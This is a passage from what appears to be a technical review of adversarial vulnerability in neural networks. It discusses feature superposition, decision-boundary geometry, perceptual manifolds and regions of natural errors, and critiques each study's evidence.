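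ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $b$ is a learned bias. Column $w_i$ of the matrix is the direction of feature $i$. If the directions have length 1, then before the bias and the ReLU, the readout of feature $i$ is

$$w_i\cdot h=x_i+\sum_{j\ne i}(w_i\cdot w_j)\,x_j,$$

where the sum is the interference.

Overlap helps when features are sparse, meaning that each is zero on most inputs. Suppose a model has two features but only one hidden unit. It can represent them in opposite directions, with $h=x_1-x_2$. When only the first feature is active, $h$ is positive, and the ReLU sets the second feature's readout to zero. When only the second is active, the reverse happens. The model is wrong only when both are active, which happens on one input in 10,000 if each is independently active 1% of the time. Without overlap, it could represent only one feature and would be wrong whenever the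 other was active.

The ReLU is essential to this arrangement. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that the two readouts become almost perfect as the features become sparser, whereas any linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. With more features, a negative bias can cancel small positive interference, although it also shrinks the features' true values.

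### Five features in a plane

A constructed example, with numbers that come from geometry and not from a trained network, shows how the same overlaps can produce both kinds of error. Place five features of length 1 in a plane, 72 degrees apart. Each feature overlaps with its two neighbours by $\cos 72^\circ=0.31$ and with the other two by $\cos 144^\circ=-0.81$. Ignoring the bias and the ReLU, the first feature's readout is

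$$r_1=x_1+0.31\,(x_2+x_5)-0.81\,(x_3+x_4).$$

An attacker now changes the other four features by a total length of $e$ and leaves the first alone. The readout moves most when the changes are proportional to the overlaps, and it then moves by

$$e\sqrt{2(0.31)^2+2(0.81)^2}=1.22\,e.$$

If the five features were orthogonal, the same perturbation would not move the readout. For $k$ directions of length 1 spread evenly through $m$ dimensions, the largest movement is $e\sqrt{k/m-1}$. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, that is $2e$.

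Suppose a later layer treats the first feature as present whenever its readout is above 0.5. If both neighbours have the value 1 and the other three features are absent, the first feature's readout is 0.62, so the network makes a natural error, on an input that nobody altered. With only one neighbour active, the readout is 0.31 and the answer is correct, but an attacker can push it over 0.5 with a change of length 0.16 (if feature values may go below zero). When the first feature is absent, all the inputs with a readout above 0.5 lie on one side of a flat boundary, so the natural and adversarial errors belong to the same connected piece of the error set.

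The natural error is uncommon, however. If each feature is independently active on 5% of inputs, about 1.1% of inputs contain only the two neighbours of some absent feature. If each is active on 1%, the figure is 0.05%. Superposition is worthwhile when features are sparse because such combinations are rare, but an attacker can produce them at will.

### Changing the amount of superposition

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition makes toy models easier to attack. They trained 30 models, each with 100 features and 20 hidden units, and controlled superposition indirectly by varying how often the features were active, from every input to one in ten. They measured superposition by adding up the squared lengths of all the feature directions and dividing by 20, the number of hidden units. A feature that the model represents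 has a direction of length about 1, and one that it ignores has a length near 0, so this gives the number of represented features per dimension. A value above 1 means that the model uses superposition.

The attack changed each input by up to 10% of the average input length to make the reconstruction as bad as possible. Models with more features per dimension were more vulnerable. When Gorton and Lewis used an attack aimed at single output features, this correlation was about 0.99. The one clear exception was a dip in vulnerability where the models arranged their features in opposite pairs.

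Changing how often features are active also changes the inputs being attacked. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should hide part of the effect rather than create it, because fewer ReLUs transmit the attack when fewer features are active. Their second experiment avoids the problem by keeping the data the same and training the models adversarially, on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, adversarial training lowered both the vulnerability and the number of features per dimension. In a pair of models they compared in detail, different features overlapped about twice as much on average in the ordinary model as in the robust one.

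Gorton and Lewis conclude that superposition and robustness each control the other, at least in toy models. Their first experiment is better evidence than their second that superposition causes adversarial examples, because adversarial training might reduce superposition as a side effect and make models robust in some other way as well. The adversarially trained models were often more robust than their amount of superposition would predict, which Gorton and Lewis attribute to how the overlaps are arranged.

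Elimadi (2026, *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*) reproduced the effect of adversarial training in the same toy model, but only at four sparsity levels chosen from the range where the effect was consistent. Elimadi proposes that adversarial training makes a model drop its non-robust features, leaving fewer to store. To test this, Elimadi multiplied 30 features by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2, and counted the small ones as non-robust. The adversarially trained model dropped exactly those 70 at every sparsity level, while the ordinary model dropped none at two of the levels.

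This result is neat but not very surprising. The attack size was about 0.9 or more, a tenth of the average input length, which comes almost entirely from the large features. A small feature never exceeded 0.2, so an attacker could completely overwhelm it, and the model lost little by ignoring it. Ignoring real non-robust features may do more harm, since networks trained without them are less accurate.

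### Predicting attacks from the arrangement of features

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026; titled *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* in the 2025 version) studied classification instead of reconstruction. In its artificial task, each input is a sparse list of numbers that count as evidence for different classes, and the correct label is the class with the most total evidence. A linear network compresses the list into $m$ dimensions and reads out a score for each of $k$ classes. The researchers could recompute the correct label after every attack, so they counted only attacks that left it unchanged.

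Let $W_e$ be the matrix that compresses the input, $w_s$ the readout direction of the original class, and $w_t$ that of the class the attacker wants. For a given length, the perturbation that most increases the target's score relative to the original class's score is

$$\delta\;\propto\;W_e^{\top}(w_t-w_s).$$

In the trained networks, evidence for a class enters the hidden layer along roughly the same direction that the readout uses for that class. The best attack therefore also changes the evidence for unrelated classes, in proportion to how much each class's direction overlaps with $w_t-w_s$. The perturbations that PGD found matched this prediction closely, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97, compared with about 0 for random perturbations.

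The match is weak evidence about the cause of the vulnerability, because $W_e^{\top}(w_t-w_s)$ is the gradient of the score difference. PGD follows gradients, so it should find roughly this direction in any linear network, with or without superposition. Shi and colleagues also caution that the formula alone doesn't show that superposition is the cause.

The controls are more informative. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network learned orthogonal directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. Stevinson and colleagues also varied the number of classes per dimension for two widths of the hidden layer, and measured robust accuracy:

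| Hidden layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 per dimension | 3 per dimension | 4 per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The number of classes can't explain the whole pattern, although having more classes could by itself make the task harder. Ten classes in five dimensions gave 87.2%, while four classes in two dimensions gave 75.8%. In another control, the researchers forced one class's direction to stay orthogonal to all the others. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not change the evidence for that class.

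### Correlated features and attacks that transfer

The toy models use superposition when features are sparse, but how they arrange the directions also depends on which features tend to be active together. Stevinson and colleagues propose that training arranges features that are often active together so that they interfere as little as possible. They tested this by training networks from different random initializations on three versions of the data.

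In the first version, the inputs were independent. Each network learned a different arrangement, and an attack made for one network fooled another only 5% of the time. In the second version, the inputs for certain pairs of classes were always active together. The networks learned orthogonal directions for the paired features, and 33% of attacks transferred. In the third version, each class tended to be active together with its neighbours in a fixed circular order. The networks learned nearly identical arrangements, apart from rotation, and 98% of attacks transferred. Rotating the whole arrangement does not change the best attack, because it leaves every overlap unchanged.

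This suggests how superposition could produce both transferable adversarial examples and the adversarial bugs that Crawford and colleagues found, which have little effect on other networks. Correlations in the data would produce some of the same overlaps in every network, and the rest would depend on each network's random initialization. Nobody has shown that the overlaps behind real adversarial bugs vary in this way.

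Superposition is also consistent with the fixed-shift experiment, in which a network learned to classify clean pictures from mislabelled, attacked ones. Gorton and Lewis suggest that an attack activates combinations of useful features that interfere with its target, so a new network can learn something useful from them. This is compatible with Ilyas and colleagues' account of non-robust features, but Stevinson and colleagues put more emphasis on how the network stores a feature. They argue that a feature that is fragile in one network could be robust in another that stores it orthogonally to the directions that matter for the decision.

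### Attacks on image classifiers

To test the account on photographs, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches. Just before the output, they inserted a narrow layer that forced the class directions to overlap. For CIFAR-10's ten classes, the layer had 2, 3, 5 or 10 dimensions. An attack that changed the prediction from truck to car also lowered the score for horse and raised the score for ship, as expected from the overlaps. Across classes other than the original and target, the correlation between the predicted and measured effects was 0.89 with two dimensions and 0.16 with ten. ResNet-50 networks showed the same trend.

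Much of this trend probably follows from the geometry of a narrow layer. For small perturbations, the measured effect on class $c$ is $w_c\cdot\Delta h$, where $\Delta h$ is the change in the narrow layer, and the predicted effect is $w_c\cdot(w_t-w_s)$. In two dimensions, $\Delta h$ has to point at least roughly towards $w_t-w_s$ for an attack to succeed, so the measured and predicted effects are likely to be similar. The correlation shows that attacks disturb other classes in a predictable way, but not that the overlap made the attacks easier.

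A separate comparison measures vulnerability itself. It gives the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 transformers on clean pictures, on pictures with common corruptions such as blur and noise, and under PGD attack at an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 2/255:

| Dimensions before the output | Clean | Corrupted | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
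| 10 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |

Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that adversarial weakness is not just a general effect of low capacity. If it were, robust accuracy should fall along with clean accuracy as the layer narrows. But the figures are also evidence against superposition in this layer as the main cause. Widening the layer from two dimensions to ten reduced the average overlap between class directions from 0.61 to 0.12, yet it did not make the network harder to attack. Of the pictures the network classified correctly when clean, it still classified about 20% correctly under attack with two dimensions and about 15% with ten.

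Features may still overlap in earlier layers, where the researchers did not control superposition. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, as their artificial task shows, but not that it is necessary. They suggest it may be the main cause in networks with limited capacity and a secondary one in others, because an attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation.

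### Estimating superposition when the features are unknown

The features in an ordinary trained network are unknown, so researchers estimate them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a long list of directions and describes each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet18 networks for ImageNet, some ordinary and some adversarially trained. The more robust the network, the better the autoencoder reconstructed its activations from a fixed number of directions. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, since fewer stored features should be easier to describe.

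They could not think of another explanation, but at least one is plausible. Adversarial training might make the activations vary in fewer ways, for example because the network discards fine detail, and simpler activations would be easier to reconstruct whether or not features overlapped less. Shi and colleagues also note that nobody has tested the possible confounds.

Gorton and Lewis also found that attacked pictures activate more of the autoencoder's directions than clean ones. In the last of the network's four stages, PGD raised the average number of active directions from 126 to 351, while a simpler one-step gradient attack barely changed it. The increase under PGD would be expected if attacks work by interference, but an autoencoder might also need more directions to represent any unfamiliar activation.

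Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, measured superposition differently and got a conflicting result. Let $p_i$ be the share of an autoencoder's total activity that comes from direction $i$. They define the effective number of features as

$$F=\exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Bigr),$$

and divide it by the number of neurons in the layer. If four directions are equally active and the rest are silent, $F$ is 4. If one direction accounts for nearly all the activity, $F$ is close to 1. In toy models with known features, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the true amount of superposition.

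Bereska and colleagues found that the effect of adversarial training on superposition depended on the task and the size of the network. If superposition caused adversarial vulnerability in general, adversarial training should reduce superposition in every case. With two classes, adversarial training as much as doubled the effective number of features, but with ten it reduced the number by up to 60%. Wider networks were more likely to gain features. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features and the late layers gained up to four times as many. When the researchers made that network a quarter as wide, the late layers no longer gained features.

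The two studies of ResNet-18 don't necessarily contradict each other, because they used different datasets and different measures. An autoencoder can spread its activity over more directions and still reconstruct the activations more accurately. Neither measure captures how much features overlap, which is what matters for interference. A network could store more features and become more robust if it kept them away from the directions an attacker can exploit. Even so, Bereska and colleagues' results make it hard to argue that adversarial training works mainly by reducing the number of features. Shi and colleagues conclude that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but that it is unclear how often this mechanism operates in deep networks or whether it is ever necessary.

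### Do overlapping features cause natural errors?

The five-feature example predicts that a network will err on an unaltered input when several active features overlap with an absent one. A test would compare the error rate on unaltered inputs that contain such combinations with the rate on otherwise similar inputs. Gorton and Lewis, Stevinson and colleagues, Bereska and colleagues, and Elimadi study attacks and adversarial training and do not report this comparison, so their experiments do not test whether overlapping features also cause errors on unaltered inputs.

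Stevinson and colleagues' accuracy figures provide some indirect, mixed evidence. When they widened the narrow layer of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 from two dimensions to ten, the average overlap between class directions fell from 0.60 to 0.12, and natural errors fell from 5.5% to 2.8%. On CIFAR-100, widening the layer from 20 dimensions to 100 reduced the average overlap from 0.16 to 0.05, but accuracy stayed at about 83%. Overlap may therefore reduce accuracy only when it is severe. Even on CIFAR-10, the very narrow layer may have lost useful information for reasons other than interference.

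A link between overlapping classes and particular mistakes would be hard to interpret, because a network's failure to tell two classes apart may cause their directions to overlap. Stevinson and colleagues found that similar classes, such as cat and dog, had directions close together, and they suggest that this arrangement reflects which classes the network confuses. When they used a pretrained transformer that made almost no mistakes on CIFAR-10, the class directions were about equally spaced and their order varied between random starts.

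According to Shi and colleagues, Kong and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce interference between features by splitting each neuron into several neurons with fewer connections, while keeping the total number of nonzero weights the same. This improved ordinary accuracy on artificial logic tasks and in several kinds of image classifier, and the gain on the logic tasks was largest where each neuron had been handling many features. Kong and colleagues attribute the improvement to reduced interference. But splitting the neurons at random worked nearly as well, and the change also made the networks wider, so the experiment doesn't isolate interference as the cause.

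There is also a theoretical reason to expect fewer natural errors than adversarial ones. Ordinary training penalizes interference on training inputs, and the correlation experiments suggest that it moves features apart if they are often active together. Stevinson and colleagues therefore expect attacks on superposed features to leave the data manifold by activating combinations of features that natural data never produce. If they are right, natural errors from interference should be confined to combinations that are rare in training. Some of these combinations could be common where people use the network, and inputs that produce them would be a good place to look for a systematic failure region caused by superposition.

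## Measurements of decision regions in trained image classifiers

Whatever their cause, errors close to natural images might be scattered through pixel space in tiny isolated pockets or joined into large regions. An adversarial example in a large region might have a natural failure next to it, while one in an isolated pocket does not.

### Pockets or broad regions

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) describes adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that are hard to find by randomly sampling around an image. It compares them to the rational numbers, which a random draw almost never hits even though there is one arbitrarily close to every real number. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) illustrates the comparison with a classifier for positive and negative numbers that is right on every irrational number and wrong on every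 rational one. This classifier is almost always right but has errors arbitrarily close to every number. The 2016 paper objects that the analogy doesn't explain why a deep network would learn such a strange rule.

The analogy cannot hold literally for a network because a network's scores change continuously with the input. If a wrong class has a strictly higher score than every other class at one point, it also does throughout a small ball around that point. Measurements are needed to determine how far the errors extend beyond such balls.

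In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they extend a long way, because networks behave almost linearly. Suppose a classifier's score is $w\cdot x$, and an attacker may change each of the $n$ input values by at most $\epsilon$. The perturbation $\eta$ that raises the score most is $\epsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(w)$, and it raises it by

$$w\cdot\eta=\epsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i|=\epsilon\,\|w\|_1=\epsilon\,m\,n,$$

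where $m$ is the average size of a weight. For a CIFAR-10 picture with $\epsilon=8/255$ and weights of size 0.01, the score rises by 0.96. Changing every value by the same amount but with random signs typically moves it by only 0.017, about 55 times less. On this view the exact perturbation matters little. Any perturbation that points far enough in the direction of $w$ crosses the boundary, so the errors fill a broad region.

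For a deep network, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced $w$ with the gradient of the loss, which gives a one-step attack called the fast gradient sign method. The attack is exact for logistic regression because that model is linear. At $\epsilon=0.25$, the attack raised logistic regression's error rate from 1.6% to 99% on the task of distinguishing handwritten 3s from 7s. A deeper network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of attacked digits at the same $\epsilon$.

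Their direct evidence for contiguity was weaker. They moved an image of a 4 along the attack direction and plotted the network's scores for the ten digits. The network misclassified the image over a wide range of perturbation sizes, which shows a contiguous stretch of errors, but only along one line through one image.

The linear explanation has not held up well in its exact form. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that lines in the fast-gradient-sign direction tended to cross more of a network's linear pieces than lines in random directions. This contradicts the assumption that the network is linear near the input. PGD also beats the one-step attack, though its extra steps would gain nothing if the network were linear. But broad error regions do not require exact linearity, because a score can keep rising along a line even if its slope changes many times.

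### How many directions lead to errors

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, went beyond a single line by counting how many directions, all at right angles to one another, lead from an image to an error. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss at the image. Suppose that an attack succeeds if it raises the loss by $\gamma$, and that perturbations may have length up to $\epsilon$. If the loss is roughly linear, a direction $r$ of length 1 works when

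$$g\cdot r\ge\alpha\|g\|,\qquad \alpha=\frac{\gamma}{\epsilon\|g\|}.$$

The squared components of $g$ along perpendicular directions cannot add up to more than $\|g\|^2$, so at most $1/\alpha^2$ perpendicular directions can work. An attacker who may use five times the length needed along the gradient ($\alpha = 1/5$) has at most 25 such directions. The number of directions therefore depends on the allowed length as much as on the network.

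On MNIST, with perturbations of length 5, an average of 44 perpendicular directions fooled a fully connected network, and 25 of these also fooled a second, deeper network. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89% of the time. The mixtures presumably had positive weights, since reversing an adversarial perturbation usually moves the image away from the boundary. Convolutional networks had only about 15 such directions, and about two of them transferred. Random mixtures still fooled the two convolutional networks 80% and 63% of the time.

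These results are good evidence against isolated pockets, but a length limit of 5 is large for MNIST, and a smaller limit would have given a lower count. In a related measurement by Tramèr and colleagues, a neural network's boundary was on average 1.64 away in the adversarial direction.

Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance between different models' boundaries. In the adversarial direction, the boundaries of two ordinary networks were 0.32 apart on average, so a perturbation that slightly overshoots one boundary will often cross the other. In random directions and in the direction of the nearest test image from another class, the boundaries of most pairs of models were also closer to each other than to the original image. Different models therefore also place their boundaries similarly between natural images. Attacks do not always transfer, however. They also built a variant of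 MNIST on which attacks did not transfer between a linear and a quadratic model.

Later work extended the measurements to CIFAR-10. *PubDef* (2023) examined 264 adversarial examples for each of three pictures and found some evidence that those made on robustly trained networks lie in a low-dimensional subspace, though three pictures are too few to support much. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, used 100 correctly classified pictures, ten from each class. For each picture they searched for the shortest perturbation that changes the network's classification, then for the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on until they had 50.

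The table shows how many of the 100 pictures had an error within a given $\ell_2$ distance along the first and tenth of these directions. The counts follow from the accuracies that Paiton and colleagues report.

| Distance | Ordinary network, direction 1 | Ordinary network, direction 10 | Adversarially trained, direction 1 | Adversarially trained, direction 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
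| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

For every image, the ordinary network made an error within the usual perturbation limit of 0.5 in each of ten perpendicular directions. The perturbations for this network stayed hard to see in all 50 directions, but those for the adversarially trained network became noticeable from about the twentieth direction.

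Flat boundaries could not produce fifty directions. The shortest perturbation meets a flat boundary at a right angle, so any direction perpendicular to that perturbation runs parallel to the boundary and never reaches it. Nine flat boundaries, one for each wrong class, would therefore allow only about nine directions, so the rest must come from curved boundaries.

Paiton and colleagues also tried 100 random directions within the space spanned by the ones they had found. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as they added dimensions, and they conclude that adversarial examples are neither isolated nor caused by sharp protrusions of the boundary. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because they counted only directions that reached the boundary before any pixel left its valid range. In the ordinary network, at least 40% of directions met this condition, so they may have found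 no boundary in up to 60%. The method also stops at the boundary, so it doesn't test whether the errors beyond it are connected. The adversarial bugs that Crawford and colleagues identified, which small random changes often undo, look somewhat like pockets. The 2013 picture is probably wrong for most of the errors that ordinary attacks find, but it may be partly right for some.

### Connected classes and curved boundaries

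*Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) gives empirical evidence that the inputs a deep network assigns to a label form a connected region, meaning that a continuous path within the region joins any two of its points. This evidence cannot be conclusive, because researchers can test only some pairs of points.

If the result is right, a path of images that the network labels "cat" connects a dog picture that an attack has made it mislabel as "cat" to a photograph of a real cat. The set of errors could still be disconnected. The path runs from an error to a correct answer, so it crosses the true class boundary somewhere, and two mislabelled dogs might be joined only by paths that pass through real cats.

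The 2017 paper also reports that boundaries near natural images tend to have negative curvature, and Paiton and colleagues found the same in ordinary networks. In their convention, curvature is negative where the boundary bends away from the image. They computed how sharply the boundary bends in each perpendicular direction along its surface, using 50 pictures and ten adversarial directions for each. At every boundary point, curvature was positive in some directions and negative in others. The boundary bent more sharply within the adversarial subspaces than within random ones, and more sharply near adversarial examples than at boundary points between two test pictures.

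Adversarial training flattened the boundary and moved it farther from the inputs. The boundary's distance and curvature depended much more on the training method than on architecture or test accuracy. This fits earlier evidence that natural accuracy and off-manifold robustness can vary separately, although Paiton and colleagues compared only a few networks.

### Perceptual manifolds

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tried to measure how much of image space each class takes up. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class $c$ as the set of images that it assigns to $c$ with high confidence:

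$$\mathrm{PM}_c=\{x\in[0,1]^D : p(c\mid x)>p_0\},$$

where $D$ is the number of pixel values and $p_0$ is usually 0.9. To sample this set, they start from an image of uniform random noise and repeatedly change it in the direction that raises the log-probability of $c$, clipping any pixel that leaves the valid range. They stop as soon as the probability exceeds $p_0$.

They estimated the dimension of the set in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances $\lambda_j$ of the samples along their principal directions:

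$$d_{\mathrm{PR}}=\frac{\bigl(\sum_j\lambda_j\bigr)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}.$$

If ten directions have equal variance and the others have none, the ratio is 10. The other estimate, two-nearest-neighbour, compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In a space of dimension $d$, the ratio of the second distance to the first exceeds $\mu$ with probability $\mu^{-d}$, so the median ratio is about 1.035 in 20 dimensions and 1.0014 in 500. The number of samples this method needs grows exponentially with the dimension, so it gives only a lower bound for high-dimensional sets.

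| Images | Participation ratio | Two-nearest-neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Natural CIFAR-10 pictures of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network, one class | about 3,060 of 3,072 | at least 500 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | about 250 | about 150 |

The gap was larger still for ImageNet. For an ordinary ResNet-50, the participation ratio was above 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural pictures of a class. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, gave similar results at that resolution. Because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, Salvatore and colleagues use the term "exponential misalignment" to mean that a network confidently assigns to a class exponentially many images that people would not put there.

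They propose that this explains adversarial examples, because a set that fills nearly all of image space must be close to every image. The error-volume theorems concern the dimension of the data or of the whole image space, while this proposal concerns a property of the network that training can change. Their illustration is a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in the cube of possible images. The expected squared distance to it from a random point is about

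$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\Bigl\{0,\sqrt{d/6}-R\Bigr\}^2,$$

where $R$ is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The 6 appears because the difference between two random pixel values has variance $1/6$. Each of the $D-d$ directions that the ellipsoid lacks therefore adds $1/6$ to the squared distance, and the second term is the remaining distance within the ellipsoid's own directions.

For CIFAR-10, the squared distance is about 509 when $d$ is 20. When $d$ is 3,072, it is about 11 with the radii that Salvatore and colleagues use, although they quote about 50. Even a squared distance of 11 means a distance of 3.3, well above the usual attack limit of 0.5. The formula also shows that distance depends on a set's radii as well as its dimension. A ball of radius 1 has all 3,072 dimensions, but its expected squared distance from a random point is 468. The ellipsoid is closer because its radii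 are between 6 and 30.

Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks of varying robustness. Networks with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds, and those manifolds were farther from random starting points. The squared distance fell from about 600 for the lowest-dimensional manifolds towards zero for the highest-dimensional ones. They found the same trends among ImageNet networks.

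The samples also changed. Those from ordinary networks looked like noise, but a network with 71% robust accuracy produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer for a few classes, whose participation ratios were between 80 and 140. A network with 43% robust accuracy still had a ratio of 3,016 for frogs, and all of its samples looked like noise. Evidently, a network can become much more robust while the measured dimension of some classes stays close to the maximum.

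### Does the sampling method produce the result?

The estimate for ordinary networks largely reflects the starting noise. Salvatore and colleagues used a million samples for CIFAR-10 and report a participation ratio of about 3,060. The same number of samples of unaltered uniform noise would have a ratio of about 3,063. An ordinary network confidently labels a noise image as a cat after only a tiny change, so the samples are almost the same noise images that the procedure started with.

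Starting from photographs instead of noise would probably give a very different estimate of dimension. An ordinary network also needs only a small change to classify a dog photograph as a cat. A million photographs altered in this way would vary in nearly the same directions as the originals, so their participation ratio should be near 10. Salvatore and colleagues repeated the procedure from natural images to check the distances, which were strongly correlated with those from noise and slightly shorter. That supports their claim about distance but not the one about dimension.

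Strictly speaking, every perceptual manifold has all 3,072 dimensions, even in a robust network. A network's probabilities are continuous, so any image with a probability above 0.9 is surrounded by a small ball of images that are also above 0.9. Networks differ in how the samples spread out, and the participation ratio is very sensitive to uneven spread. If all 3,072 directions have variance 1, the ratio is 3,072. Raising the variance of one direction to 100 lowers the ratio to 769, although the samples still vary just as much in the other directions.

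The choice of threshold is another difficulty. Robust networks typically give their correct answers on test images a probability of only 60–70%, while ordinary networks often give 95% or more. A threshold of 0.9 therefore excludes typical photographs of a class for a robust network but not for an ordinary one. The procedure also has to move farther from the noise to reach that threshold in a robust network, which could itself lower the participation ratio.

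Several problems weaken the correlations as evidence of a cause. Dimension and distance come from the same sampling runs, so when a run moves far from its starting noise, the distance rises and the samples may lose the noise's even spread. Robust accuracy is also, by definition, partly a measure of distance. The 18 networks differ in design, size, training data and training method, any of which could affect both quantities. None was trained to have low-dimensional manifolds, so a better test would be to train networks to have them, keeping the data and architecture fixed, and then attack those networks.

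The work shows that in ordinary networks, almost any starting image, including noise, is very close to regions that the network confidently assigns to each class. Goodfellow and colleagues had already seen part of this in 2014, when an MNIST network gave more than 50% probability to some digit for 98% of noise images. The newer work also shows that noise must be changed much more before robust networks classify it confidently.

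### Changing the geometry inside a network

Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, changed a network's geometry instead of comparing existing networks. They work with representations rather than pixels. They train one hidden layer at a time with the loss

$$\Bigl|\frac{d_F}{d_B}-\alpha\Bigr|+\beta L_{\mathrm{CE}},$$

where $d_F$ measures the squared distances between representations of inputs from different classes, $d_B$ does the same for inputs from one class, and $L_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is an ordinary classification loss. The target ratio $\alpha$ is slightly above 1, so the training keeps each class fairly compact and separate from the others.

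On MNIST and small greyscale versions of CIFAR-10 images, networks with three hidden layers were about as accurate as ordinarily trained ones. Their accuracy fell more slowly under the fast gradient sign method and random noise, and deeper layers were more robust than shallow ones.

Ren and colleagues intervened on the geometry, so their result is stronger evidence about causes than a correlation across networks. But they also replaced ordinary end-to-end training with layer-by-layer training, so the distance ratio may not explain the result. One-step attacks are also weak tests, since a network can resist them while errors remain just as close to the inputs. A more convincing test would use PGD attacks on larger networks trained layer by layer, with and without the distance term.

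Durgule (2026) warns in *Geometry Is Not Robustness* against judging robustness from another kind of geometry, the path a PGD attack takes. He trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and trained two of them adversarially at $\ell_\infty$ limits of 0.1 and 0.2. Their average loss along the attack paths rose to similar final values, 0.388 and 0.440, but under attacks of size 0.2, one network had 8.35% robust accuracy and the other 68.24%.

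The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Durgule recorded the paths at size 0.1, where the two networks had similar robust accuracies (73.0% and 75.3%) and one would expect similar loss curves. The gradients give a better reason for caution, because the more robust network had the less regular attack paths. At the first step, successive gradients had an average cosine similarity of 0.20 in that network, which was trained at 0.2, and 0.76 in the network trained at 0.1.

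### Do these regions contain natural images?

Each measurement starts from a correctly classified image or from noise and alters it until the network's prediction changes. This locates the learned boundary but doesn't measure how many unaltered photographs lie on the wrong side of it. An error region can be connected and full-dimensional, and pass close to every natural input, without containing any of them. The classifier in the 3,072-coordinate example has such a region, which fills a large part of a half-space.

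Some evidence suggests that the regions measured here consist mainly of unnatural images. Stutz and colleagues found that ordinary attacks on letter images move almost at right angles to the data manifold. Most samples from the perceptual manifolds look like noise, which has no correct class, so it is questionable to call a network's answer to such an image an error. For CLIP, Salvatore and colleagues required a similarity of at least 0.6 between image and text. Natural photographs that match a simple description typically score about 0.3, so CLIP's "cat" manifold leaves out typical photographs of cats.

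Contiguity in pixel space also does not describe failures such as those on overturned vehicles, which are close together in pose but not in pixels. The 2017 connectedness result does not provide the path from an adversarial example to a natural failure that the overlap claim needs, because the true class of the images may change along the way.

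## Evidence on whether natural errors form contiguous regions

To find out whether natural errors form regions, researchers need many errors that no attack produced and a space in which to compare them. Some render 3D objects and map a network's errors across camera and lighting settings. Others search the errors on an existing test set for groups of similar images.

### Maps of errors over viewpoint and lighting

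In the pose experiment by Alcorn and colleagues, the median object was correctly labelled by Inception-v3 in only about 3% of random poses. Poor rendering probably doesn't explain this, because the network correctly labelled 83.23% of pictures of the same objects upright from 36 common viewpoints. Changing the light's brightness made little difference.

Correct answers occupy small areas of pose space, and errors fill most of the rest. Correctly classified poses were mostly close to the camera and at particular rotations, while confident errors were spread about evenly over the range of every coordinate. Alcorn and colleagues also took correctly classified poses and changed one coordinate at a time, trying 100 random values for each. The table shows the median results (yaw, pitch and roll are the three rotations).

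| Coordinate changed | New values that caused an error | Smallest change that caused an error |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 42% | 2.0 pixels |
| Vertical position | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
| Distance from camera | 81% | 5.4% of the object's area in the picture |
| Yaw | 69% | 10.31° |
| Pitch | 83% | 8.02° |
| Roll | 81% | 9.17° |

These figures are good evidence that errors are not scattered at random. If they were, changing any coordinate of a correct pose would cause an error about 97% of the time. Also, if 83 errors were placed at random among the possible pitch angles, the nearest would typically be about 2 degrees from the starting pose, but the actual distance was 8 degrees. Correct poses therefore tend to lie near other correct poses. Small, separate patches of correct poses would not divide the remaining space, so most errors probably form one connected region, though the experiment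 does not prove it.

AlexNet, an older network, misclassified 99.9% of the poses that Inception-v3 misclassified with high confidence. This is weak evidence that the networks' errors are related, because AlexNet also misclassified 99.67% of random poses of the same objects. A more informative result is that 27.7% of the errors made by another network, ResNet-50, had the same wrong label as Inception-v3's, out of 1,000 possible labels.

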